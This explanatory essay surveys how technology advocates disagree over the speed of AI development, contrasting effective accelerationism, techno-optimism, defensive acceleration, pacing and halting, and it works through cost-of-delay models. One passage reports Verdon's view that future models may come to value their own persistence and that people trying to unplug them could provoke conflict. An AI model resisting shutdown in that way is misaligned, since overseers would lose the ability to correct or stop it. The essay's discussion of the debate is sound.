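# Accelerating, defending or slowing down: how technology advocates disagree about AI development

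## The three questions that divide technology advocates

Technology advocates hold that new technology is the main source of human welfare and deserves encouragement. Few doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) can bring large benefits, but they disagree about how fast companies should develop it. Some want development to go as fast as possible, some want to speed up only the technologies that protect people, some want AI companies to slow down, and others want them to pause training of more capable systems.

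Technology advocates disagree about the pace of AI development even when they have similar hopes for technology. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants everyone to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wants companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Yet in the essay where he argues for this, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and adds that his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023), who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, calls the costs of even a decade of delay "incredibly high" but makes an exception for AI, which he thinks calls for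 unusual care.

Most of the disagreement comes down to three questions:

1. Is rapid development of AI safe?
2. Do regulators deserve trust?
3. Is the central danger misuse by many people, or power in the hands of a few?

Misuse here means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, such as by carrying out cyberattacks or making biological weapons. Concentration of power means that a few companies, officials or governments control advanced AI and nobody else can check them. Many advocates of caution worry more that an AI system will escape human control altogether. That concern relates mainly to whether rapid development is safe, because it applies no matter who owns the system.

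### How the answers come apart

Advocates who agree on one of these questions may disagree on another. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI business, reposted Amodei's essay in September 2026 and added "Dario is right". The two men agree about speed but disagree about the role of officials. Amodei wants governments to make every leading AI company admit outside evaluators. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Musk doubts an official without deep technical knowledge can judge whether a model is fit for release. He would rather give competitors a week or two to test each other's models, because rivals have a reason to look for faults. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, also backs slowing down. He proposes a standards body, modeled on the authority that oversees American brokers, that the industry would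 probably have to fund.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's premise that commercial competition can become a race to the bottom on safety, but rejects the idea that the industry should police itself. Because Amodei asks for government rules, their positions are closer than Karpf's title suggests. They still disagree about how much say a competing company should have over the terms of the race.

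People who distrust regulators also disagree about how fast to develop AI. Andreessen warned in 2023 that regulation could produce a cartel of government-approved AI vendors, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors, and concluded that everyone should build faster. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin likewise began by arguing for caution about new regulation, but then discussed legal liability and a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial-scale computing hardware.

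People who fear concentrated power also disagree about how fast AI should advance. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible under competition. One of its founders, who used the pseudonym Beff Jezos, objects in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that top-down control cannot survive corruption at the top of the hierarchy. In a March 2023 conversation, recorded in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he recalled that the founders had bonded over their dislike of people who seek to control others' lives. Buterin has a similar fear that AI might let a political elite of 500 people, or a board of five, control a whole country. But while Beff would leave the choice of technologies to the market, Buterin thinks the pursuit of profit alone will not lead to the right ones.

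In 2023, Buterin ran polls asking whether people would prefer a monopoly or a ten-year delay for a technology too dangerous for general release. Respondents overwhelmingly chose delay on each of the three platforms he used and for each of the three monopolists he proposed. They were self-selected, so the results are weak evidence of what the public thinks. But the results do suggest that people who like technology can dislike monopoly more than waiting, at least in a hypothetical case.

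The three questions are logically independent, but in practice people's answers cluster. Anyone who thinks that rapid AI development could end in human extinction has a strong reason to want some authority able to stop it, even a clumsy one. Party politics predicts people's positions less well. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, points out that Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill. In an informal Twitter poll cited in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, effective accelerationists split about evenly between left and right.

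### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The company that releases them cannot recall the copies. Open weights matter to both sides of the argument over misuse and power because they keep a few firms from owning the technology but also give criminals the same abilities.

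Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Developers train a modern model on data and then test what it does, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Kaste (2025) reported that some researchers think this method, which produced ChatGPT, has also made alignment harder to work out.

The worry grows with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Such AI could pose an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Buterin argues that islands of civilisation would remain to rebuild after a nuclear war, an artificial pandemic or the worst case of climate change, but a superintelligence that turned against people might leave no survivors.

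An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, such as factory smoke that neighbours breathe. Buterin uses air pollution as his example of a harm that later technology reduced, but only because people set out to reduce it. Similarly, an AI company earns the revenue from an early release, while strangers may bear the cost of a cyberattack that the model made possible. If so, competition alone will tend to make AI development too fast.

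Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, disputes the premise, arguing that companies already face "significant liability" for harm, so each has reason enough to train its models safely at its own pace. His argument is fair for damage that a court can trace to a company and the company can pay for, but weak for a catastrophe that would exceed any company's assets. People who want to slow down worry mainly about catastrophes.

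A pause halts the training of more capable AI systems for a fixed time or until developers meet a condition. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, supports pacing, but he still expects progress to be rapid, just slower than it could be.

### Where the camps came from

The Extropians of the 1990s were a small, largely libertarian circle who expected technology to overcome ageing, scarcity and perhaps the human body. They argued on mailing lists about nanotechnology, mind uploading and settlement in space. A veteran of those lists, writing in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, regards e/acc as a revival of those subjects under a new name. The cautious camp shares some of this history, since Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading advocate of stopping AI development, also took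 part in those discussions.

The word "accelerationism" has another source. Nick Land, a British philosopher who began writing on the subject in the 1990s, described capitalism and technology as a single process that drives itself and needs little human direction. In a footnote, Beff credits him with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Andreessen took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from him, as the critic Molly White notes in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*. According to The New Atlantis, Land found readers in the technology industry after 2016, when public anger at the industry led some of its members to look for an explanation in philosophy.

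Writing on existential risk developed during the same period. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual definition in 2002. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to the dangers of AI in 2005. A year later, he and the economist Robin Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias*, from which the forum LessWrong grew. Wealthy entrepreneurs supported this work for years, and The New Atlantis compared them to financiers who support the arts. They had little reason to take sides until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

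### The public quarrel

Beff Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as Guillaume Verdon, announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it, but the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted. That November OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Prospect described this as a clash between "doomers" and accelerationists, a framing that White called a trap because the debate has far more than two sides. The argument over slowing intensified on Saturday 12 September 2026, when Amodei published his essay at ten in the morning, Eastern time. By seven in the evening Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed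 its direction, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it should restrain. Within days Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had opposed a coordinated slowdown. On 30 November Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied the next day that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international deal.

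What counts as fast AI development has changed since 2023. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier, but now wrote most of the software at the leading AI firms. That November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a score of 174 against a previous high of 169 (Epoch AI, "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026"). Eight days later, Zvi's *AI #195* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched it. Because such models now help build their successors, deciding how fast to develop AI partly means deciding how far to let AI set the pace. Zvi thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but adds that they might not.

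### Five positions

The table gives each camp's typical answers. Techno-optimists in Andreessen's sense share most of e/acc's conclusions but don't rely on its philosophy. Buterin holds the defensive position, which he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Amodei and Altman favor pacing. Lifland and Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a halt.

| Position | Is rapid development safe? | Do regulators deserve trust? | Misuse or concentration of power? |
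|---|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationism | Yes; competition adapts better than any plan | No; central control fails and invites corruption | Concentration, above all through political control |
| Techno-optimism | Yes; delay is the greater danger | Mostly no; rules protect large firms | Concentration, through a cartel that government protects |
| Defensive acceleration | For protective technology, yes; AI needs special care | In part; wary of new rules, open to liability and an emergency brake | Both, with particular fear of concentration |
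| Pacing | Only if safety work keeps up | In part; governments should set common rules and require outside checks | Misuse, alongside loss of control and the power of authoritarian states |
| Stopping | No; it could end in extinction | Enough to negotiate and enforce a halt | Neither comes first; loss of control does |

Individuals often fit more than one row. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* said in 2023 that the groups were fluid and that insiders disagreed even about definitions. Both founders of e/acc have said that they support work on alignment. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) defends a slower frontier, arguing that smooth progress is fast progress. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomes deliberate pacing but insists that a handful of companies must not control it, which puts him near Amodei on speed and near Buterin on power. Andreessen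 and a social-media account devoted to warnings of AI catastrophe both approved of Buterin's essay, and the host of the podcast 80,000 Hours thought that combination might be unique. Musk signed the 2023 letter, later founded an AI company, and in 2026 endorsed pacing but doubted that officials could judge what they would have to regulate.

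## Effective accelerationism and its arguments from physics and markets

Like many technology investors, the founders of effective accelerationism want AI to advance as fast as possible, but they argue for it from thermodynamics. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, and the pseudonymous bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022, with Verdon writing as Beff Jezos. It is a list of short points, which they introduce as "quickly put together". The movement's name began as a joke about effective altruism. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and some had taken up the dangers of AI. The founders "decided to troll them a bit", Verdon recalled in a conversation transcribed on diyhpl.us.

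The notes derive a moral aim from physics and separately argue that competition adapts better than central control. Someone who thinks the physics is nonsense could still accept the argument about competition.

### Life as a user of energy

Physicists call the part of a system's energy that can do useful work its free energy. Sunlight, food and petrol are all sources of it. Using it up produces entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder, and a living thing keeps itself in order by taking in free energy and giving off waste heat. Beff and bayeslord build on this in five steps:

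1. Matter with an outside supply of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.
2. Life arose in this way, and it replicates because more copies use up free energy faster.
3. Intelligence speeds up the process by letting organisms find patterns that lead to resources. Companies, states and markets do the same on a larger scale.
4. Futures with bigger and smarter civilisations are therefore more probable.
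5. People should follow this "will of the universe" and help the process along.

For the first step of their argument, the founders cite the physicist Jeremy England, who called the process he studied "dissipative adaptation." England built on the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which applies to a small system in surroundings at temperature T. It states that the probability of a sequence of changes, divided by the probability of the exact reverse, is exp(Q/kT), where Q is the heat that the changes release and k is Boltzmann's constant. Changes that release a lot of heat are therefore rarely reversed. If the heat released is ten times kT, for example, the forward sequence is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

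From this, England derived the minimum heat that anything must give off to copy itself at a given rate. He also argued that matter driven steadily from outside can move step by step into arrangements that absorb energy well, because the steps in which it absorbed and released a lot of energy are the hardest to reverse. This is a serious proposal about how lifelike order might arise before natural selection begins.

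The theorem doesn't establish the founders' claim that the universe "exponentially favors" some futures over others, because it compares a process only with its own reversal. How likely matter is to reach an arrangement also depends on where it starts and what stands in the way, which is why a rock can lie in the sun for a million years and remain a rock. The notes contain no calculation that extends the result from molecules to companies or civilisations. Even Turing Church, which is sympathetic and agrees that people should align themselves with the will of the universe, argues that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's.

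### From what happens to what people should want

Even if the physics were right, it would only describe what tends to happen. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that such a description does not by itself tell anyone what they ought to do. A reader commenting beneath the notes imagined a doctor who won't treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor may be right about the nitrogen cycle, but that gives the woman's family no reason to let her die.

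The founders write that matter captures free energy and converts it "to more entropy", but when they discuss the will of the universe, they write that civilisations convert free energy "to utility". This change of words makes it easy to miss the gap between physics and values. Unlike entropy, utility isn't a physical quantity. A wildfire turns free energy into entropy very quickly, so anyone who thinks a city is better needs a standard of value that doesn't come from thermodynamics.

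Verdon has since tried to supply one. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold, he described pleasure and pain as noisy signals of whether an organism will persist. He argued that ethics should therefore aim at persistence itself, and measure progress by how much free energy a civilisation captures. He uses the Kardashev scale, a logarithmic measure of the power a civilisation commands, from that of a planet to that of a star and then a galaxy. He prefers this to maximising pleasure, which he thinks leads to slot machines and people lying drugged in virtual-reality headsets.

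Verdon has a point about the headsets, but explaining why pain evolved does not settle what people should value now. People who use contraception enjoy sex, which evolution tied to reproduction, while choosing not to reproduce, and they make no mistake in doing so. Verdon also appeals to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose theory says that organisms minimise a quantity called free energy. Friston's free energy is a statistical quantity that roughly measures how badly an organism's model of the world predicts what it senses. Verdon, by contrast, wants civilisation to capture as much thermodynamic free energy as possible. He says that the two are connected and that he is preparing work on this with researchers from Friston's school, but the shared name alone doesn't establish the connection.

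### Whether people have a place in it

If capturing energy is the measure of good, it doesn't matter what captures it. Machines that enclosed the sun in solar panels would capture more than ten trillion times the power that humanity uses today, and they would get the same score even if every human had died and the machines felt nothing.

Beff and bayeslord openly accept much of this. They write that their movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", where "substrate" means the material a mind runs on. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. They add that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared its successors. That is true, and people may be glad of it, but it was no reason for the species that died out to welcome their replacement.

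The founders argue that "zombie" intelligences, machines that feel nothing, would lose out to conscious ones, so nobody needs to worry about them. They offer no evidence for this. Readers of the forum LessWrong disagreed about the claim. One argued that consciousness must be useful because evolution arrived at it on the way to human abilities, and another complained that neither side had produced testable predictions. Even if the founders are right, the conscious minds that win out might not include people.

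*Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2023) went further, concluding that Verdon advocates actions he himself thinks would probably kill everyone, and that he regards that outcome as good. Eliezer Yudkowsky had a similar impression, and wondered what he and Verdon would debate if they agreed about which actions lead to which outcomes. Commenters objected that Verdon plainly cares about consciousness. One said that Verdon doesn't expect extermination because he trusts markets to select against anything that destroys so much value. Mowshowitz also cited surveys in which only about 15% of people who used the e/acc label endorsed the position he attributed to its founder. His reading seems too strong if based on the notes alone, because not caring whether minds are biological is different from wanting humans to die. But the notes give no reason why a more capable successor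 should keep humans around.

Hsu put this worry to Verdon in 2026 on behalf of people who would veto any future without human beings in it. Verdon replied that natural selection biases everyone towards their own genes and ideas, and that people should step back and consider the whole. He expects some people to change their genes with the help of machines and others to merge with machines, while wholly artificial minds develop alongside them. He expects people who stay exactly as they are to slowly lose out. He did say that humans needn't give up their brains, since a brain runs on about 20 watts and nobody has explored how far biological intelligence could go. But when Hsu summed up the e/acc goal as control of energy, and called it quite different from the happiness of apes, Verdon agreed that this was fair.

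### Variety and central control

The argument for competition starts from a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which relates the speed of adaptation to variety. A simple version applies to companies. Suppose companies of type *i* hold a share *pᵢ* of the market and grow at rate *fᵢ*, and the average growth rate is *f̄*. Types that grow faster than average gain share, which raises the average at the rate Σ *pᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*)², the variance of the growth rates. If all companies grow at the same rate, the variance is zero and selection cannot raise the average.

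Beff and bayeslord argue that central control destroys this variety. Planners use crude models of a complicated system, information degrades as it passes up to them, and they suppress differences because a uniform system is easier to run. Even total surveillance wouldn't solve this, because planners couldn't steer a whole civilisation with any model simple enough for people to understand. In their view, an adaptive system will eventually overtake a static one.

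In the Manifold interview, Verdon applied this to AI. He thinks the greatest danger is a huge gap in capabilities, because a company or country far ahead of the others could predict and dominate them. He fears that very large wars could follow if each country had a single all-powerful AI, and he thinks many AIs of similar strength would have no incentive to clash on that scale. He therefore considers many competing AIs safer than one AI under central supervision.

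Economic history lends this some support. Market economies outgrew the planned economies of the twentieth century, partly because no planner could gather what millions of buyers and sellers knew. Detailed rules for AI would also go out of date quickly. But the comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of many competing AIs under common safety rules. Aircraft manufacturers, for example, still compete even though all their planes have to pass airworthiness tests.

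Fisher's theorem also supports the founders' argument less than they suppose. Fitness in the theorem means the rate of growth, whether or not that growth benefits anyone else. The theorem applies equally to bacteria in a hospital evolving resistance to antibiotics. Selection also reduces the variety it depends on. As the fastest-growing type takes over the market, the variance falls towards zero unless something creates new types. Free competition could therefore end with one dominant AI company, which is close to the outcome Verdon fears most, so preserving variety may require rules.

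Externalities are another difficulty for the argument from markets, since competition favours a company that skimps on testing if strangers bear the damage. Taxing the harm, or making companies liable for it, can correct this without dictating what they build. This still requires a central authority, but one that needs to know far less than the planners the founders criticise.

Their argument is weakest on irreversible errors. Evolution works by eliminating variants that fail, which is effective as long as each failure is local and other variants survive. If one failure can destroy everything, each additional experimenter adds to the risk. For illustration, if twenty developers each ran an independent 1% risk per year of causing a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one would cause it would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18% a year.

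Verdon would dispute the assumption of independence, since he expects good AI systems to protect computer networks and public health against bad ones. More competitors could reduce the danger if defence is strong enough, but they increase it if attack is much easier than defence, and the theorem doesn't establish which condition holds.

Hsu raised the same problem in the interview, suggesting that critics of e/acc would accept as much variety as possible, provided someone kept the risk of a disaster for humans as low as possible. Verdon answered, "you can't make that trade", because rare and unpredictable events are also the source of disruptive innovation. But many institutions do make that trade, including high-containment laboratories, where biologists work with dangerous viruses without letting the viruses escape. Containment slows the work and rules out some experiments, but it keeps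 much of the benefit.

Verdon's comparison with investing leads to the same conclusion. He said that people who take calculated risks in the stock market see their wealth compound, while those who stay out of it do not. But a single return of minus 100% ends the compounding for good. His reply is that a civilisation that stops developing technology may be wiped out by an asteroid it could have deflected. That is a good argument against stopping for ever, but a few decades' delay would add very little to the risk, since the last asteroid known to have caused a mass extinction struck about 66 million years ago.

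Competition might also push people out gradually, without any single disaster. A company that lets AI make its decisions may be faster and cheaper than one that waits for human approval, and its rivals will have to copy it or shrink. Verdon trusts capitalism to align the interests of humans and machines because he thinks exchange turns selfishness into a kind of "emergent altruism". This has worked tolerably well among humans, who nearly all have labour to sell and mostly have some political power. His argument is less reassuring if machines can do every job for less than it costs to feed a person. Trade could still benefit both sides in principle, but human wages might not cover living costs.

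### If nobody can stop progress

Verdon also told Manifold that "you don't actually have the power to stop progress". He argues that some rebellious group would always carry on building, and that if America and China agreed to pause, they would secretly continue, because the gains are too large to give up. He uses the slogan "accelerate or die" to argue that people and countries who hold back will lose out to those who don't.

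Buterin (2025), in *Galaxy brain resistance*, criticised this kind of reasoning, although his target was a post by the company Mechanize. Mechanize argued that people should hasten full automation of the economy because it is bound to happen. The conclusion doesn't follow, since something inevitable can still be worth delaying, as most people think death is.

Buterin adds three objections. A small number of people and businesses make a large share of the progress in AI, so if one stopped, another would not immediately take its place and progress would slow noticeably. A company that refuses to build something can also set an example that others follow later. Finally, companies have options besides racing or shutting down. Mechanize, for example, could build tools for partial automation, which would prolong the period when people working with AI outperform AI alone.

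The strength of Buterin's point about scarce talent depends on how far the followers are behind. If they trail by a few months, a leader who stops alone delays the frontier by about that much. Buterin also suspects that people mostly invoke inevitability to justify what they already wanted to do for money or power. He may well be right about their motives, but their claim could still be true.

"Accelerate or die" is a better argument than plain inevitability because it gives each competitor a reason to hurry, but it doesn't show that competitors as a group should hurry. Two countries in an arms race may each be right not to disarm alone, yet both may be better off with a treaty they can verify. It may be impossible to verify a treaty on AI, but Verdon's only evidence that cheating would defeat one is how much a cheater could gain.

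Inevitability is also hard to reconcile with Verdon's other beliefs. He thinks people steer the world towards the outcomes they dwell on, a process he calls hyperstition, so those who obsess over an AI catastrophe make one more likely. He says the world is far more steerable than most people realise, and believes AI regulation would have been much heavier without e/acc. If so, people can affect how fast AI develops.

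Verdon may mean that the outcome is fixed but people can influence how they reach it, since he says they can avoid "unnecessary suffering on the way there". But people who want to slow AI hope to change how and when that outcome is reached. Verdon also can't use physics to determine which suffering is unnecessary, because he said in the same interview that suffering isn't an objective quantity from the standpoint of physics.

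### What Verdon conceded

Verdon's posts are a poor guide to the views he will defend at length. In 2026 he described Beff Jezos as a character he had created to counterbalance the prevailing concern with safety. He said he took the opposite position because social media rewarded extremes.

Verdon concedes more in conversation. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, by a viewer who leaned towards e/acc in practice, reports that after an hour with Leahy, a critic of fast AI development, Verdon granted that it might be right to ban some technologies. In March 2026, he debated Buterin on whether anyone can steer acceleration, in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*.

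By the time of the Manifold interview, he was arguing that alignment should also involve people adapting their culture to the persistence of machines, as well as fitting machines to human wishes. He argued that today's models have little or no interest in their own survival because each one starts up, works from its notes and shuts down. If that changes, people who want to unplug the machines or bomb data centres could provoke the conflict they fear.

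Verdon used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks it must be balanced with some central control. He reasons that because only a little information can reach the top of a hierarchy, the top should exert only a little control, as a central bank does when it sets one interest rate and leaves everything else to companies. A tax on harm or a simple liability rule would fit that description well. Verdon allows that some regulation of AI might be acceptable, but he thinks every current proposal has the wrong scope and would prefer none until people understand how the technology works. Those who want to slow AI down also cite this lack of understanding, but they conclude that companies should understand their models before making them more powerful.

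## The cost of delay and the techno-optimist case for speed

Marc Andreessen lists both founders of effective accelerationism among his "patron saints", but he bases his case for speed on economic history rather than physics. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he claims that technology makes people richer and keeps them alive, so anyone who slows it down causes deaths. Economists and philosophers have tried to weigh those deaths against the risk of human extinction. Their conclusions about the best policy range from launching superintelligence at once to never launching it, depending on their assumptions.

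### Andreessen's argument

The manifesto is mostly a string of short declarations that begin "We believe". They contain an argument with five steps:

1. Economic growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology.
2. Populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources have limits, so only technology can keep growth going for ever.
3. Growth brings health, knowledge and everything else worth having.
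4. Innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, and the other 98% goes to everyone else.
5. AI can solve problems of every kind, including disease, car crashes and pandemics, so slowing it will cost lives.

Andreessen calls the deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

Economists mostly agree that better technology explains the long rise in income per person, but Andreessen is less reliable on where that technology came from. He credits free markets, and counts the Green Revolution and the internet among technology's successes. But governments and charitable foundations paid for much of the plant breeding behind the Green Revolution, and the American defence department funded the network that grew into the internet.

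### What Nordhaus measured

The 2% figure comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who studied the extra profit a firm earns by keeping some of the gains from its own innovations. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) estimated these profits for American business outside farming and concluded that they were a minuscule fraction of what society gained. A 2004 version put the share at about 2.2% for 1948 to 2001, so Andreessen reports it fairly.

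However, the figure is too narrow to fully support his argument. It is an average over half a century of American innovation, most of it in industries where rivals could copy a good idea. If only a few companies can afford to build frontier models, they may keep a larger share of the gains. The figure also covers only how firms and customers divide the gains, and leaves out externalities such as pollution.

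Innovators keep only 2% of the benefits they create, which is a good reason to subsidise research but gives little reason to trust a company's choice of release date.

### Objections and Andreessen's answers

David Meyer states his objection in the title of *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Fortune, 2023). Andreessen insists that techno-optimism is "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", and that he takes people as they are. Yet he lists socialism, social responsibility and "trust and safety" among the things he opposes, and he looks forward to a population of 50 billion and goods as cheap as pencils. Meyer is right about the manifesto, but Andreessen could still be right about the cost of delay.

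Other critics worry that the gains will go to the rich. Andreessen replies that every fall in prices works like a pay rise for everyone who buys the product, and he quotes Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coke as everyone else. This is a good answer for chatbots, which cost little to copy, but a worse one for housing or nursing care. He grants that machines take some choices away from people, but thinks abundance gives them more freedom than they lose.

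A bigger problem is that Andreessen doesn't argue in the manifesto that AI is safe. He lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a "demoralization campaign" against technology. He had tried to answer the worry four months earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World*, arguing that AI is code that people own and control, that it has no wish to kill anyone because it isn't alive, and that people who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis. It is fair to ask for testable predictions, but whether AI is alive has little bearing on whether it is dangerous. A chess program reliably steers the game towards checkmate without wanting anything, and a much more capable system with a badly chosen aim could do great harm in the same way. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published counterarguments to the manifesto, Andreessen permanently blocked him on Twitter, according to the *Techno-Optimist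 Manifesto* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

Calling delay murder goes too far. If delaying a cure is murder, then so is an investor's decision to back a photo-sharing app instead of a malaria vaccine. By the same reasoning, someone who hurried AI into a catastrophe would be guilty of murder on a far larger scale. Still, if a cure comes late, people die who would otherwise have lived, and anyone who proposes a delay should be willing to estimate how many.

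### How much safety a year must buy

About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8.2 billion. Suppose that safe AI would end all those deaths on the day it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 60 million lives. If the delay also lowered the chance of human extinction by Δ, it would save Δ × 8.2 billion lives on average. The two are equal when

Δ = 60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73%.

For people now alive, a year's delay does more good than harm only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold falls to about 0.07 points. AI would still save six million lives a year in that case, roughly ten times the number that malaria kills.

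The calculation slightly overstates the harm of waiting, because an earlier launch would save those lives only if it went well. With a 20% chance of extinction at launch, the threshold drops from 0.73 to about 0.59 points. The calculation also counts every death equally. If AI gave the people who would otherwise die this year ten more years on average, while extinction took forty years from the average person, the threshold measured in years of life would be about 0.18 points. That adjustment no longer applies if AI ends ageing, because an 85-year-old would then have as many years to lose as anyone else.

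Counting future generations lowers the threshold much further. About 130 million babies are born each year. If the people born at that rate over the next thousand years count as much as people now alive, extinction would mean the loss of another 130 billion lives, and the threshold falls to about 0.04 percentage points. With a million years of births, it falls to roughly one in two million.

Waiting also carries a risk of extinction, though, from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If those dangers add up to 0.1% a year and safe AI would remove them, a year's delay has to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to leave the total risk no higher, no matter how many future people are counted.

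The hard part is estimating how much a year of delay would reduce the risk from AI. If researchers can remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a year's delay lowers a 20% risk by two percentage points, but a 1% risk by only a tenth of a point. Much of the disagreement over delay is therefore about how dangerous AI is now and how fast safety research is advancing.

### Jones's stopping rule

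Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how long society should run an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), running the AI for T years multiplies consumption per person by exp(gT), where g is the growth rate. Humanity survives with probability exp(−δT), where δ is the annual risk of extinction. One more year brings extra growth but puts everything at risk, including the wealth the AI has already created. Society should stop when

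u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ.

Here u(c) is the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from consumption c, and u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in America at about $250,000 and annual consumption at about $40,000, so the ratio today is about 6.

Suppose AI brings 10% growth with a 1% annual risk. The right-hand side is 10, so society should run the AI until the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10 times consumption. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and this ratio rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. It therefore rises by 4 when consumption grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% a year that takes 40 years, by which time the chance of extinction is 1 − exp(−0.4), or about one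 in three.

At 2% annual risk, the right-hand side is 5, which is below 6, so society should never start using AI. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and doubling one of them changes the best policy from using AI for forty years to not using it at all.

The answer also depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth diminishes, which economists describe with a number γ. Logarithmic utility has γ = 1. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, Jones's utility function becomes 7 − 1/c. People today have a utility of 6, and no amount of wealth could raise it above 7. The value of a year of life is now 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by just 57%. Society should therefore stop after four and a half years, at a cumulative risk of about 4%. The growth rate and the annual risk are the same as before, but extra wealth now adds too little utility to justify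 much risk.

Longer lives change the result again. In a second model, Jones treats society's adoption of AI as a single gamble and asks what risk of extinction would be worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. AI may also raise the average lifespan to 200 years.

| Diminishing returns | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, double lifespan | Infinite consumption, same lifespan | Infinite consumption, double lifespan |
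|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Stronger (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Stronger still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In Jones's model, extra years of life do not have the diminishing returns that extra money does. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year for impatience and another 1% for the chance of dying. Halving the death rate cuts the total from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a given stream of future wellbeing worth a third more. That gain alone would justify a risk of up to 25%.

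Andreessen's case is therefore much stronger as a claim about medicine than as a claim about growth. In Jones's model, poor people should also accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them and they have less to lose. This is awkward for investors, since the wealthy people who direct AI companies have the least to gain from further consumption, although they would benefit from longer lives like everyone else.

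Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. As he acknowledges, many people think extinction is worse and would demand a lower risk. He also leaves out the possibility of pausing while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added pauses to the model. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, he found that some assumptions favour a pause. Jones (2025) later found, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, that most of the scenarios he considered justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, or roughly $300 billion for the United States, even if future generations are given no weight.

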